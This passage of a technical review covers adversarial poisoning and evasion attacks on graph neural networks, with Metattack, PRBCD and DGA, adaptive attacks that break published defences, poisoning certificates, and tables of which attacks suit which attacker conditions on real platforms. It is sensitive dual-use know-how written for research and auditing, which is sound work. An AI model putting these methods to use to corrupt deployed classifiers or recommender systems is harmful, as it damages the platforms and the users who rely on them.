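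The attack on Ogbn-Papers100M, a graph with 111 million nodes, targeted single nodes and used a different model, PPRGo. PPRGo replaces repeated mixing between neighbours with one weighted average, whose weights come from a version of Google's PageRank. Computing these weights involves inverting a matrix, which would be impractical to repeat for every change to the graph. But changing one node's incoming links alters only one row of that matrix, so the Sherman–Morrison formula can give the new weights without another inversion. The attack used less than 11 GB of memory.

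These results are for evasion attacks, where the victim's weights are fixed. They show that an attacker can compute structural gradients on very large graphs, but not that the attacker can differentiate through training on graphs of that size.

### Poisoning without a training run for every flip

Erdogan and colleagues turn PRBCD into a poisoning attack by unrolling training at each update, as Meta-PGD does. Each training run updates a whole block, so the number of runs depends on the number of updates instead of the number of flips. An attack with 250 updates would need 250 runs on PubMed, compared with 2,216 for Metattack at a 5% budget. The attacker must still store the training history, and *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* suggests using fewer training steps on larger graphs. Using fewer steps may weaken the attack, as it did when Zügner and Günnemann shortened Metattack's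 training on CiteSeer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues go further with their differentiable graph attack (DGA), which fully trains the surrogate only once, on the clean graph. DGA gives every pair of nodes a score that starts high for existing edges. In each round, it adds random noise to the scores and links each node to the few others with the highest noisy scores. It then trains the surrogate for one step on this sparse graph, always starting from the weights learned on the clean graph. Finally, it uses the gradient of the attack loss to update the scores.

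After the last round, DGA compares the scores with the original graph to find the most promising flips. It then draws several random sets of flips, favouring the most promising ones, and keeps the set with the best attack loss. The budget matters only when DGA draws the flips, so one optimisation can be used for any budget.

The table compares Meta-Self with DGA-FOA, the version of DGA that leaves out an edge's effect on the training step. The victim is a retrained GCN and the budget is 5%.

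| | CiteSeer | Cora | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 71.8% | 83.6% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy after Meta-Self | 66.9% | 75.5% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy after DGA-FOA | 66.9% | 78.1% | 87.0% |
| Time, Meta-Self | 114 s | 172 s | 225 s |
| Time, DGA-FOA | 14 s | 15 s | 13 s |
| Memory, Meta-Self | 17.6 GB | 22.0 GB | 18.5 GB |
| Memory, DGA-FOA | 1.3 GB | 1.6 GB | 1.1 GB |

DGA is 8 to 17 times faster and uses 13 to 17 times less memory. Liu, Wang and colleagues' claim that it does nearly as much damage as the best earlier attacks holds on CiteSeer, but on PolBlogs it does less than half as much as Meta-Self. With a 1% budget, DGA does more damage than Meta-Self on CiteSeer and Cora, but less on PolBlogs. One training step from clean weights probably approximates retraining better when the graph has changed only a little.

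Another version, DGA-FDA, estimates how an edge affects the training step by comparing gradients at two slightly different sets of weights. In most tests, it did worse than DGA-FOA, which leaves this effect out. Leaving out the same effect made Metattack almost useless, but DGA simulates only one training step, so it has much less of the effect to leave out.

The comparison with Meta-Self looks reasonable, since accuracy on Cora after that attack is close to the 75.8% reported in GraD's paper. The comparison with GraD is less convincing, because accuracy on Cora after GraD's attack was 82.3% here but 71.4% in its own paper, which tested the whole graph instead of the largest component.

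DGA saves time and memory on small graphs, but it still stores a score for every pair of nodes. The largest graph in its main experiments has 2,485 nodes. On Ogbn-Arxiv, the scores alone would take 115 GB. DGA would need something like PRBCD's blocks to handle large graphs, although Liu, Wang and colleagues say it can handle them easily.

### How large a graph has anyone poisoned?

Gradient attacks can poison graphs of at least 169,343 nodes, if poisoning only requires that the victim retrain on the altered graph. Geisler and colleagues used PRBCD to attack single nodes of Ogbn-Arxiv, a graph of that size, with the weights fixed, then retrained a GCN on the result. When the attacker could change a quarter as many edges as the target had, the attack succeeded on 92% of targets before retraining and 82% after. With half as many edges, it succeeded on 99% after retraining.

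SGA, an earlier attack than PRBCD, saves memory by searching a small subgraph around the target. In a comparison with PRBCD at the smaller budget, SGA succeeded on 52% of targets after retraining. The paper that introduced SGA had already tested it on a graph of around 200,000 nodes and also poisoned graphs by retraining after an evasion attack, so a slightly larger case may exist.

These attacks change only a few of Ogbn-Arxiv's 1.17 million edges, which can hardly affect the learned weights. They work by rewiring the target's neighbourhood, which retraining doesn't repair. Spoiling the training of a whole model is harder. The largest clear case of an attack that optimises through training is on PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes, about a ninth as many as Ogbn-Arxiv. Erdogan and colleagues lowered a GCN's accuracy on it to 12%. Both graph sizes are lower bounds, since other experiments may have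 attacked larger graphs.

### Steps that have no useful derivative

PRBCD attacks the victim directly, so the victim must be at least approximately differentiable. An attacker can avoid this requirement by attacking a surrogate and hoping the damage transfers, as Metattack's did to DeepWalk on some graphs. An attacker who wants the victim's own gradient has to work around any non-differentiable step.

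Sometimes the derivative exists and the software has removed it, as with the isolated fake nodes in NIPA's comparison with FGA.

#### Hard thresholds

Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes whose feature overlap falls below a threshold. This decision jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so its derivative is undefined there and zero everywhere else. Attackers usually replace the jump with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve whose width they must choose.

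A more accurate substitute for the threshold gives a weaker gradient. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and two papers have a similarity of 0.05. A sigmoid of width 0.05 has a slope of 3.9 there, which is easy to follow, but it keeps 27% of an edge that the real model deletes. A sigmoid of width 0.005 keeps almost none of the edge, but its slope is only 0.009.

An attacker who changes only edges doesn't need the substitute. Changing edges doesn't affect feature similarity, so the attacker can work out in advance which new edges would survive and search only among those.

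#### Matrix truncation

GCN-SVD splits the adjacency matrix into components and keeps only the strongest few. This truncation usually has an exact derivative, but the derivative becomes very large when the weakest component kept and the strongest one discarded have nearly the same strength, and it doesn't exist when they tie.

For example, keeping only the strongest component of a matrix with 1 and 0.99 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere leaves 1 and 0 on the diagonal. Raising 0.99 to 1.01 changes the result to 0 and 1.01. A smooth substitute could weight each component by its strength, but when the strengths are nearly equal, both weights would be about one half, and the result would resemble neither real output. The truncated matrix is also generally dense, so the memory problem returns.

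#### Medians and quantiles

A median has a derivative, but it is zero with respect to most of the data. The median of 1, 2 and 9 is 2, and a small change to the 9 does not change it. A GNN that takes medians over neighbours would therefore give the attacker a gradient of zero for most neighbours.

Geisler and colleagues' Soft Median replaces the median with a weighted average, in which values far from the median get exponentially smaller weights. A temperature parameter controls how quickly the weights fall. For the values 1, 2 and 9, whose median is 2, the Soft Median is 1.74 at a temperature of 1 and 1.99 at 0.2. At very high temperatures, it approaches the ordinary average of 4.

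The Soft Median is part of a defence, so the operator deploys the smooth version and the attacker can differentiate the real model. Replacing ordinary averaging or summing with the Soft Median lowered accuracy only slightly on clean Cora-ML, from 84.2% to 82.4% for one architecture and from 82.6% to 82.1% for another. In some tests, it resisted corrupted inputs better than the exact median.

Conformal prediction uses a quantile of the calibration scores to decide which classes to include in each prediction set. An attacker can smooth the quantile in the same way and replace the yes-or-no decision to include a class with a sigmoid. But even a small error in the quantile can change which classes are in a set, so the attacker should check the final graph with the exact procedure.

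#### Majority votes

The vote behind a robustness certificate gives no gradient, because a small change to the graph usually doesn't change the prediction for any random copy. The attacker can average the predicted probabilities instead, but the average and the vote can give different results. If three copies give "theory" probabilities of 51%, 51% and 10%, theory wins the vote two to one, although its average probability is only 37%.

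Each update also needs a pass through every copy, so a vote over 1,000 copies takes about 1,000 times as much computation as a single prediction. EvA avoids computing the derivative by using the certificates directly to guide its search.

#### Text that people must be able to read

Some graphs have text at their nodes, such as the abstracts of papers, which a language model turns into vectors. An attacker can differentiate with respect to a vector and use the gradient to choose a new one, but a real node needs text, and there may be no readable text that produces the new vector.

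The attacker could relax the choice of words as PGD relaxes edges, by giving every word in the vocabulary a weight at each position. A second model that scores how natural the text sounds could supply a smooth penalty for gibberish. Both are approximations, and the attack can lose much of its effect when the weights are turned back into whole words. A person's judgement that a passage makes sense has no derivative, so it may work better to write many readable candidates and test each one on the surrogate.

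#### Choices made during training

Unlike evasion, poisoning with meta-gradients requires a differentiable training procedure. Gradient descent is differentiable, but growing a decision tree isn't, because the procedure chooses each split from a list of options. Many operators also train several GNNs and deploy the one with the best validation accuracy, which isn't differentiable either, because a small change to the graph either has no effect on that choice or switches it to a different model. The simplest workaround is to ignore the selection and differentiate through one typical training run, which works well only if the attack harms all the candidates in much the same way.

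## Does a failed attack show that a model is robust?

A failed attack doesn't show that a model is robust, because the search may have missed a harmful change within the budget. A successful attack proves that such a change exists, so the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached is an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy. A better attack may lower that limit further.

An attack can fail on a vulnerable model because the surrogate differs too much from the victim. Meta-Self, for instance, hardly affected DeepWalk on CiteSeer, even though DICE, a random baseline, did harm it. The same attack can also do well in one team's tests and badly in another's, as AtkSE did.

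A defence can also hide or distort the gradient. For example, the usual code for the Soft Median computes distances from the median only for existing neighbours, so the gradient for every absent edge is zero and a gradient attack cannot rank possible insertions.

Even with correct gradients, the search can stop at a poor solution, for instance by missing flips that do harm only in combination.

### Seven defences under adapted attacks

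In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues measured how much these failures had made published defences look more robust than they were. They sorted 49 defences by how they work and picked seven, usually the most cited of each kind, before running any experiments. They then compared two kinds of attack on each defence, transferred attacks computed on an ordinary GCN and adaptive attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence's weights, data and defensive steps.

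| Defence | How it works | How the attack adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features | Considers only edges that survive the filter |
| GCN-SVD | Keeps only the strongest components of the adjacency matrix | Weights each flip by how much of it the truncation preserves |
| RGCN | Represents each node by a probability distribution and gives uncertain features less weight | Follows the ordinary gradient, with a larger constant to keep the numbers stable when unrolling training |
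| ProGNN | Learns a cleaned graph together with the weights | Uses several surrogates, drops one term of the training loss and starts from a graph that harms a GCN |
| GNNGuard | Reduces the weight of edges between dissimilar nodes in every layer | Prevents division by tiny numbers and lets gradients reach the edges that the filter removes |
| GRAND | Trains on randomly altered copies of the features | Fixes the random seed and starts from a graph that harms ProGNN |
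| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with the Soft Median | Computes distances to all nodes, so that absent edges have gradients |

The attacker uses these simplifications only to find the edges. The final test runs the complete defence on the altered graph.

Jaccard-GCN took about half an hour to break, and GCN-SVD about three days. GCN-SVD's truncation discards many of the edges that an ordinary attack adds, and its gradient is very unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided differentiating it. For each node i, they calculated a number P_ii between 0 and 1 that says how much of a change at that node survives the truncation. A flip between i and j then gets the weight

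W_ij = (P_ii + P_jj) / 2

The attack treats the truncated graph as the truncated clean graph plus the weighted flips, a sum that is easy to differentiate. If two well-connected papers have values of 0.8 and 0.6, an edge between them keeps 70% of its strength. If two poorly connected papers have values of 0.05 and 0.03, it keeps 4%. The attack therefore mostly links well-connected papers. On Cora-ML, it lowered GCN-SVD's accuracy to 24% or less, both in poisoning with a budget of 2.5% of the edges and in evasion with a budget of 5%. An undefended GCN did far better.

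GCN-SVD removes the weak components of the adjacency matrix because Nettack mainly disturbs those. An attacker who knows this can disturb the strong components instead. Several other defences in the table also rely on a pattern that earlier attacks happened to show.

ProGNN and GRAND looked robust at first mainly because the attacks searched poorly. Against ProGNN, the edges that PGD found did harm only if the victim trained from the same random seed as the attacker's model. Training several models from different seeds and picking one at random for each PGD step largely solved this. Against GRAND, Meta-PGD stalled until it started from a graph that already harmed ProGNN; starting from one that harmed a GCN wasn't enough.

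Most of these adapted attacks still follow gradients, so a defence can defeat one gradient attack and still be vulnerable to another. Gradient-free search is also a valuable check, because the strongest attack on a single target was often a greedy one that tried every flip near the target and kept the most harmful.

#### Evasion and poisoning results

Mujkanovic and colleagues score a defence by plotting its accuracy against the attack budget. For attacks on the whole test set, the score is the area between this curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. For single targets, it is the area under the curve of targets still classified correctly. Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average compared with transferred attacks.

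A 40% reduction in the area under the accuracy curve can correspond to a much smaller drop in accuracy. Suppose a network without edges scores 60%, and a transferred attack lowers a defence's accuracy from 80% to 60% in a straight line as the budget grows to 10%. An adaptive attack that also lowers it in a straight line, but reaches 60% with a 6% budget, reduces the area above the 60% baseline by 40%. The accuracies under the two attacks never differ by more than eight points.

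Adaptive attacks did clearly more damage than non-adaptive ones in both evasion and poisoning. When the attack aimed at the whole test set, the strongest method was nearly always PGD for evasion and Metattack or Meta-PGD for poisoning. However, when the surrogate was trained with the popular Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent, Metattack did less damage than reusing the edges from an evasion attack.

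For single targets, the poisoning tests only reused the edges chosen by the evasion attack and retrained the victim model. An attack that optimised through training might do more damage, so these results may still overstate how robust the defences are.

Under the strongest attacks on the whole test set, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, GRAND mainly on CiteSeer. The researchers had tuned every defence to resist the adaptive attacks better, so poor tuning doesn't explain the results.

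The researchers then tried the attacks designed for each model on all the others. They compared the attacks on eight models, including the GCN, under both evasion and poisoning. In 15 of these 16 comparisons, the attack designed for the model did the most damage. Some transferred attacks were still strong, especially those designed for ProGNN, and the researchers published their altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. A defence that fails this test is weak, but passing doesn't prove that it is strong. For example, GCN-SVD would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed for it.

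The main experiments cover only two small graphs. The one called Cora-ML has 2,485 nodes, so its results aren't directly comparable with those on the 2,810-node graph of the same name. But the same pattern appeared in a single run on Ogbn-Arxiv, where a defence that filters edges by feature similarity looked more robust than a GCN under a transferred attack and slightly less robust under an adaptive one.

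Adaptive attacks assume more knowledge than most real attackers have, so resisting transferred attacks is useful in practice. But it doesn't show that a model is robust in the worst case.

### Memorising the clean graph

A model can also withstand every evasion attack in a test because it learned the answers for the test nodes during training. Gosch and colleagues found that this explained most of the robustness earlier researchers had credited to adversarial training.

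Those researchers had combined adversarial training with self-training. One model trains on the clean graph and predicts a label for every unlabelled node. A second model then trains on all the nodes, using these predictions where the true labels are missing. In a transductive test, the second model therefore learns the first model's pre-attack predictions for the test nodes. In tests on Cora with PGD, self-training accounted for most of the gain, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust.

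A more flexible model can exploit the leak almost completely. The model, called GPRGNN, computes

softmax( Σ γ_k · L^k · H ),  for k = 0, 1, …, K

Each row of H holds scores based on one node's own features, L is the normalised adjacency matrix, and the coefficients γ_k are learned in training. If γ₀ is 1 and the rest are 0, the model ignores the edges. After adversarial training against very strong attacks, GPRGNN behaved much like this and memorised which label went with which features. Its accuracy on Cora stayed almost constant under severe attacks. A GCN can't ignore the edges, and the accuracy of one trained in the same way fell rapidly.

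Memorising doesn't give this protection against poisoning, because the attacker changes the graph before the first model trains. In the original four-paper graph, paper 1 is a theory paper, and a model that has memorised this will resist a later attack that adds the edge 2–3. But if the attacker adds the edge before training, the first model may label paper 1 as neural networks, and the second model will memorise that wrong label.

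Adversarial training has a similar problem when the graph is poisoned. It trains the model to give stable predictions for small variations of that graph, and Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that this could reinforce the attack. They left adversarial training out of their study partly for this reason.

An inductive test rules out this kind of memorising, and Gosch and colleagues still found that adversarial training helped in that setting. On Cora-ML, GPRGNN lost about a quarter as much accuracy to an evasion attack after adversarial training as it did after standard training.

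### Models with features from language models

A GNN can take vectors that a language model produces from each node's text as input, in place of the usual word counts. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) combined eight ways of producing such vectors with three kinds of GNN to make 24 victim models. Two of the eight methods prompt GPT-3.5 for explanations or key phrases and encode its output. The others encode the text directly, using models such as LLaMA-2 and the much smaller E5-Large.

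The attacks were all poisoning attacks. Six, including Nettack, Metattack and DICE, changed edges, and three changed the letters, words or sentences of the texts. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a GCN lost, calculated from the reported accuracies and relative drops. Nettack could make five changes per target, and Metattack could change 20% of the edges.

| Graph | Nettack, traditional features | Nettack, E5-Large | Metattack, traditional features | Metattack, E5-Large |
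|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 27.3 | 24.4 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| PubMed | 18.6 | 7.8 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Part of Ogbn-Products | 9.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Part of Tape-arxiv23 | 12.1 | 10.3 | 6.7 | 3.0 |

E5-Large reduces the loss in every case, although only slightly against Nettack on Cora and Tape-arxiv23. Tape-arxiv23 contains papers from 2023 onwards, which GPT-3.5 can't have seen because its training data ends in 2021. The researchers included it to check whether language models do well only because they have already seen the papers and their topics, and they conclude that such leakage doesn't systematically explain the gains.

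They also describe the advantage over traditional features as consistent, but their results contain exceptions. With LLaMA-2's vectors, a GCN lost 14.8 points under Metattack on PubMed, more than it lost with traditional features. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, another GNN was less accurate after Nettack on Cora than it was with traditional features.

The researchers did not adapt the edge attacks to these models. They assumed a gray-box attacker who knows the graph, the texts and some labels but nothing about the victim model. A natural adaptation would be to encode the texts with a public model such as E5-Large and train the surrogate on those vectors. The attack could then pick quite different edges.

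Metattack was also unusually weak in these tests. A GCN with traditional features misclassified 25.4% of Cora's test nodes after the attack, compared with 44.1% in Zhan and Pei's experiment with the same budget. Differences in the data splits or settings may explain the gap, but it suggests that stronger attacks on these models are possible. Ma, Wang and Yan also found that changing edges and texts together did more damage than changing either alone.

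### How a recent purifier was tested

Some researchers now report adaptive tests alongside gray-box ones. In *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) report both for ProGAP, a purifier that tries to delete an attacker's edges before the GNN uses them. They attack a large graph with PGD and train a detector to tell the inserted edges from the original ones. For another graph, they leave the detector unchanged and learn two small vectors, which they add to the features of nodes that look easy to attack.

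On CiteSeer, they report these accuracies:

| Test | GCN | ProGAP |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Gray-box poisoning, Metattack, 25% budget | 57.5% | 70.9% |
| Gray-box poisoning, Metattack, 50% budget | 41.2% | 69.7% |
| Adaptive evasion | 45.4% | 66.0% |
| Adaptive poisoning | 45.6% | 67.7% |

The adaptive attacker knows the detector, the added vectors and the GNN, and does more damage to ProGAP than Metattack does with a 50% budget. The gray-box tests alone would therefore have made ProGAP look more robust than it is. ProGAP still does far better than the GCN in both adaptive tests.

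This is a better evaluation than gray-box tests alone, but the adaptive attack may be weaker than it could be. ProGAP deletes every edge that scores below a threshold, and the main text doesn't explain how the attack gets a useful gradient through that step. The main text also doesn't give the attack's budget.

The poisoning results also look as if the researchers reused edges from an evasion attack. On all four graphs, the undefended GCN's accuracy differs by less than one point between the two adaptive tests, and ProGAP does slightly better under poisoning. An attack that optimised through training would probably do more damage after retraining.

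Deletions could be another weakness of a purifier that only removes edges, because it can't restore the ones an attacker has deleted. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that deletions were unusually useful against GNNGuard, which also suppresses suspicious edges.

### What a certificate guarantees

A defence that survives many attacks might still fail against another. A certificate guarantees a minimum accuracy against any attack within a given budget. If the best known attack within that budget lowers accuracy to 70% and the certificate guarantees 50%, the worst-case accuracy is between 50% and 70%.

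Most certificates for GNNs cover evasion, but *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents one for poisoning. To protect against changed labels, the operator divides the labelled nodes into k groups, trains a separate GNN on each group's labels and takes the majority vote of the k models. To protect against changed edges, the operator divides the edges instead.

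Each changed label or edge belongs to one group, so it can affect only one model's vote. If that vote moves from the winning class to its closest rival, the lead shrinks by two. Let n_c be the number of votes for the winning class c. The prediction can't change after r changes if

r ≤ ⌊ ( n_c − max over c′ ≠ c of ( n_c′ + 1[c′ < c] ) ) / 2 ⌋

The term 1[c′ < c] is 1 if the rival class would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that seven of nine models classify a paper as theory and two as neural networks. The formula guarantees that the prediction will survive two changes, because theory would still lead by at least five votes to four. A third change could reverse the result.

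#### Too little data for each model

The guarantee covers at most ⌊k/2⌋ changes, and reaches that maximum only for a node on which all the models agree. A strong guarantee therefore needs many models, which leaves little data for each one. With 80 groups of labels on Cora-ML, each model gets about ten labels for seven classes, and the vote's accuracy on clean data falls to about 40%, compared with 79% for one GCN trained on all the labels. With 800 groups of edges, each model gets about ten edges.

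Gosch, Chen and colleagues fill these gaps with artificial data. To add labels, they first spread the few labels in each model's group along the edges to nearby nodes. They then train a GNN on the result and add its most confident predictions as further labels. To add edges, they use a GNN to predict the class of every node and link nodes that probably belong to the same class. They do this separately for each group, using only its share of the data that an attacker might have changed, so one poisoned label or edge still affects only one vote.

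#### Budgets and the cost in accuracy

With 80 groups of labels on Cora-ML, the guarantee can cover at most 40 changed labels, or about 5% of the training labels. With 800 groups of edges, it can cover at most 400 changed edges, or about 5% of the edges. Most nodes will have smaller guarantees because some models disagree.

In a small two-class experiment on Cora-ML, 66.5% of the test nodes had a correct prediction that was guaranteed against changes to 5% of the labels. The share fell to 36.2% for changes to 10% of the labels. The first figure had a standard deviation of almost 18 points between runs.

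How much clean accuracy drops depends on what the certificate covers. Gosch, Chen and colleagues report clean accuracies of about 80% for label certificates, 76% for edge certificates and 67% for certificates that cover both. Without splitting the data, a GCN reaches 79% on Cora-ML and 84% on PubMed.

To be useful, an edge certificate must also guarantee higher accuracy than a network that ignores edges, because edge changes cannot affect that network. Such a network reaches 74% accuracy on Cora-ML and 73% on PubMed. The joint certificate's guaranteed accuracy starts at 67%, below both figures, but a network that ignores edges has no guarantee against changed labels.

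#### What the guarantee assumes

The attacker may change labels and edges but may not change node features or add nodes. Features determine which group each label or edge is assigned to, and every model uses all the features, so changing one could affect many votes. Training must also be deterministic, because otherwise a model's vote could change even when its data stays the same.

The method needs a graph in which most edges join nodes of the same class. On synthetic graphs, it began to help when at least 60% of the edges did so, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, 81% do. The guarantee would still be valid on graphs without this property, but the artificial labels and edges would be too poor to produce accurate models.

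Label certificates work on graphs as large as Ogbn-Arxiv. Edge certificates don't yet, because adding the artificial edges takes too much time and memory. Neither kind can certify a GNN already trained on the whole graph, because the guarantee depends on the vote.

#### How far the guarantee is from the worst case

A certificate can be too cautious, since it counts every changed label or edge as a lost vote, though many changes would not flip a vote. To test how cautious this one is, Gosch, Chen and colleagues used Meta-PGD to attack an ordinary GCN and trained 800 models on the resulting graph. The vote's accuracy barely changed. But the attack was transferred from the GCN, so it may have failed because the GCN was a poor surrogate rather than because the vote is robust. Nobody has yet developed an adaptive attack on such a vote. According to the researchers, a gradient attack would have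 to differentiate through splitting the graph and training hundreds of models.

Searching without gradients may be easier. The attacker knows the features, so if they also know the rule for splitting the edges, they can work out which group each new edge will join. They then need to retrain only one of the 800 models to test a flip, which takes about two seconds on Cora-ML when the method adds few artificial edges. Testing all 3.9 million pairs of nodes would still take too long, but an attacker could test a few thousand promising pairs in a few hours.

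## Which attack is practical under which conditions?

An attacker who has the whole graph and the training labels and can change existing links will usually do best with a meta-gradient attack, at least on graphs of up to about 20,000 nodes. This attack needs a few hundred training runs, while a search without gradients can need hundreds of thousands. An attacker with less access has fewer options, and one who can only open new accounts has almost no tested way to poison a model.

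### The cost of 399 flips

With a 5% budget on Cora-ML, Metattack trains its surrogate once for each of its 399 flips, plus once at the start to predict the missing labels.

A genetic search that retrains the model to evaluate each candidate needs 100,000 training runs for 500 candidates in each of 200 generations. A reinforcement-learning attack that retrains after every edit, as NIPA does, needs 399,000 runs for 1,000 episodes of 399 edits.

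These settings for the genetic search and reinforcement learning are only illustrative. Retraining the model for every candidate would take 512,000 runs with the usual settings in *EvA*.

| Search | Training runs | Time at one second per run |
|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 400 | 7 minutes |
| Genetic search, 500 candidates and 200 generations (illustrative) | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| Reinforcement learning, 1,000 episodes (illustrative) | 399,000 | 4.6 days |
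| Genetic search with EvA's settings | 512,000 | 5.9 days |

Metattack also has to differentiate through each training run, which takes extra time, but it needs so many fewer runs that this hardly affects the comparison.

An attacker with many processors can narrow the gap. The 500 candidates in a generation don't depend on each other, so 500 processors could finish the genetic search in a little over three minutes. Metattack can't divide its work this way because each flip depends on the one before.

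Random variation between training runs means the search without gradients needs more of them. If 500 lists of flips are equally harmful and the measured accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best-looking list will appear about three points more harmful than average by chance, and the genetic search will keep it. Averaging ten runs per list reduces this error to about one point but raises the total to a million runs. Using the same random seed for every list removes the variation, but the search may then find flips that work only for that seed, as happened in the attacks on ProGNN.

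### Shorter runs and fewer runs

A warm start shortens each training run but doesn't reduce the number of runs. Because a single flip barely changes the graph, the attacker could continue from the previous weights instead of starting from new random ones. If each run then took 10 steps instead of 100, Metattack would need about 4,000 training steps in total instead of 40,000.

Suppose a flip moves the best value of some weight from 1 to 1.1, and each training step closes 10% of the remaining gap. Ten steps from the old value bring the weight to 1.065, whereas a run starting from zero would need 33 steps to get as close. Some gap still remains, and if every flip moved the best value by 0.1 in the same direction, the gap after each ten-step run would settle at about 0.05.

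A second error arises because the victim starts from random weights and trains only on the final graph. A GCN's final weights can depend on its starting weights, so a warm-started copy may reach weights that the victim would never learn. This is less of a problem for Metattack's linear surrogate, whose training loss has no separate local minima.

A warm start also removes part of the meta-gradient, because the attacker differentiates only through the new steps and treats the starting weights as constants. This may partly explain why DGA, which takes a single step from the clean weights in each round, did so much worse than Meta-Self on PolBlogs.

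A fixed surrogate saves far more time, because the attacker trains it once and each evaluation is then a single prediction. A training run of 100 steps takes roughly as long as 300 predictions, so the genetic search would take less than six minutes and the reinforcement-learning attack about 22 minutes.

A fixed surrogate measures evasion instead of poisoning. In the weight-swapping experiment by Zügner and Günnemann, retraining on the poisoned graph lowered accuracy by 45 points, but a fixed surrogate would have shown a drop of only 2 points. The error is much smaller for attacks on a single node because their effect mostly survives retraining.

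An attacker could combine the two methods by scoring all 500 candidates in each generation with fixed weights and retraining only for the best ten. Over 200 generations, this takes 2,000 training runs, or about 33 minutes, but it would miss any list of flips whose harm appears only after retraining.

### Searching on the real victim

If a platform retrains its model once a week, a poisoner gets about 52 informative outputs a year, one for each newly trained model.

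At that rate, the genetic search would take about 1,900 years and the reinforcement-learning attack about 7,700. Even if the platform retrained every hour, they would take 11 and 46 years. Query-based search on the victim itself is therefore rarely practical for poisoning.

An attacker with several targets in distant parts of the graph could test a different change near each one in the same week. With 20 targets, this gives about 1,040 local trials a year. But the trials aren't fully independent, because all the changes affect the same model weights. The attacker also learns little from them about how to lower accuracy across the whole graph.

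Fifty-two outputs are enough to compare a few finished attacks or check whether an attack designed on a surrogate also harms the victim. The attacker would have to undo each attack before trying the next.

A surrogate removes the limit of 52 because the attacker can retrain it at will, but the attacker needs data to train it, and the attack works only if the damage transfers to the victim's model. *IndirectAD* (2025) describes this dependence for recommender systems, where attackers add fake users with invented activity to promote an item. The attacker trains the surrogate on public or partial data from the same domain. According to the paper, data from another domain may differ more from the victim's, which would weaken the transfer.

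An attacker may be unable to get data even from the right platform. *Spattack* (2025), which attacks recommender systems trained without collecting users' data in one place, criticises earlier attacks for assuming access to all or much of the interaction data. It argues that this is often unrealistic because the data are sparse, distributed or private.

### Benchmark graphs and live platforms

The evidence for the graph attacks comes from benchmark and synthetic graphs, not from deployed systems. The weekly schedule above is an assumption. Most of the poisoning experiments train the victim model on one fixed graph, whereas a platform would keep retraining on a graph that other people are also changing.

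This matters most for attacks that take a long time to carry out. An attacker who made ten changes a day would need 40 days for 399 flips. In that time, a platform that retrained weekly would train five or six models on partly poisoned graphs and could notice the attack before it was complete. The remaining flips might also lose their effect as the graph grew.

*IndirectAD* cautions that its results on public datasets aren't direct evidence about industrial platforms. It lists obstacles an attacker would face there, including the cost of fake accounts, checks on the timing of activity, and systems that detect bots, anomalies and fraud. The same obstacles would probably affect many graph attacks, since a burst of new links from new accounts is an obvious thing to check for.

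### Which methods fit which conditions

The table below covers poisoning. "Feasible" means that the attacker could run the method, not that it would do much damage.

| Conditions | Feasible methods | Why the others drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Graph, features and training labels; any link can change; up to about 20,000 nodes | Metattack and its variants | Genetic search and reinforcement learning need hundreds of times as many training runs; structural rules make no use of the labels |
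| The same access, but only one target | Nettack | Metattack, genetic search and reinforcement learning spend many training runs on an effect that matters little here; structural rules ignore the target's class |
| The same access, but more than 100,000 nodes | PRBCD with fixed weights, mainly for single targets; cheap structural rules | Metattack needs too much memory and too many training runs; genetic search and reinforcement learning need even more runs |
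| Graph and features, but no labels; links can change | BBGA; structural rules | Nettack, Metattack and NIPA need training labels; a genetic search based on accuracy needs labels too |
| Graph only; links can change | Structural rules | The other methods need node features |
| Graph, features and labels; the attacker can only add labelled nodes | NIPA; possibly a meta-gradient attack limited to the new nodes | Nettack, Metattack and BBGA change links between existing nodes; a genetic search would need many more training runs than a meta-gradient attack |
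| Victim's outputs only; weekly retraining | No full search; at most a comparison of a few finished attacks | Genetic search and reinforcement learning get only 52 results a year; surrogates and structural rules need the graph |
| Full data, but training has no useful derivative | Genetic search or reinforcement learning on the attacker's own copy | Meta-gradients are unavailable unless the attacker finds a smooth substitute |

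Most published attacks require changing existing links, so an attacker who cannot do that cannot use them, even with full data. An attacker who lacks only the victim's outputs can still use every surrogate attack.

Methods that need no access to the model can still be too slow for large graphs. Hosseini and colleagues compared their edge-deletion attack with NAG-R, an earlier black-box attack whose running time grows with the square of the number of nodes. NAG-R finished on a graph of 7,650 nodes, but on one of 19,793 nodes it exceeded the four-day limit with both victim models. Their attack needs only five or six measurements for an average node in PubMed. The number of queries is higher, because each measurement averages the target's score over many search requests.

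### An auditor with full access

Suppose an operator asks its security team how much damage a poisoner could do to a classifier trained on Cora-ML. The team has the graph, features, labels and training code, and can retrain the model at any time.

A sensible first test is Metattack with its cross-entropy loss replaced by the loss from GraD or MetaDist. Where possible, the auditor can differentiate through the real model's training, which removes the uncertainty about whether the attack will transfer from a surrogate. Repeating the attack on five data splits and training ten victim models on each poisoned graph, as Zügner and Günnemann did, takes 2,050 training runs. At one second per run, that is about 34 minutes, plus the time to compute the meta-gradients.

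The auditor can then start a genetic search from the lists of flips that Metattack found. *EvA* suggests combining gradient and evolutionary search as future work. An auditor has time for the 28 hours that 100,000 runs take, and the search can score the complete procedure, including steps that have no derivative. If it finds a much more harmful list, the gradient attack missed something important.

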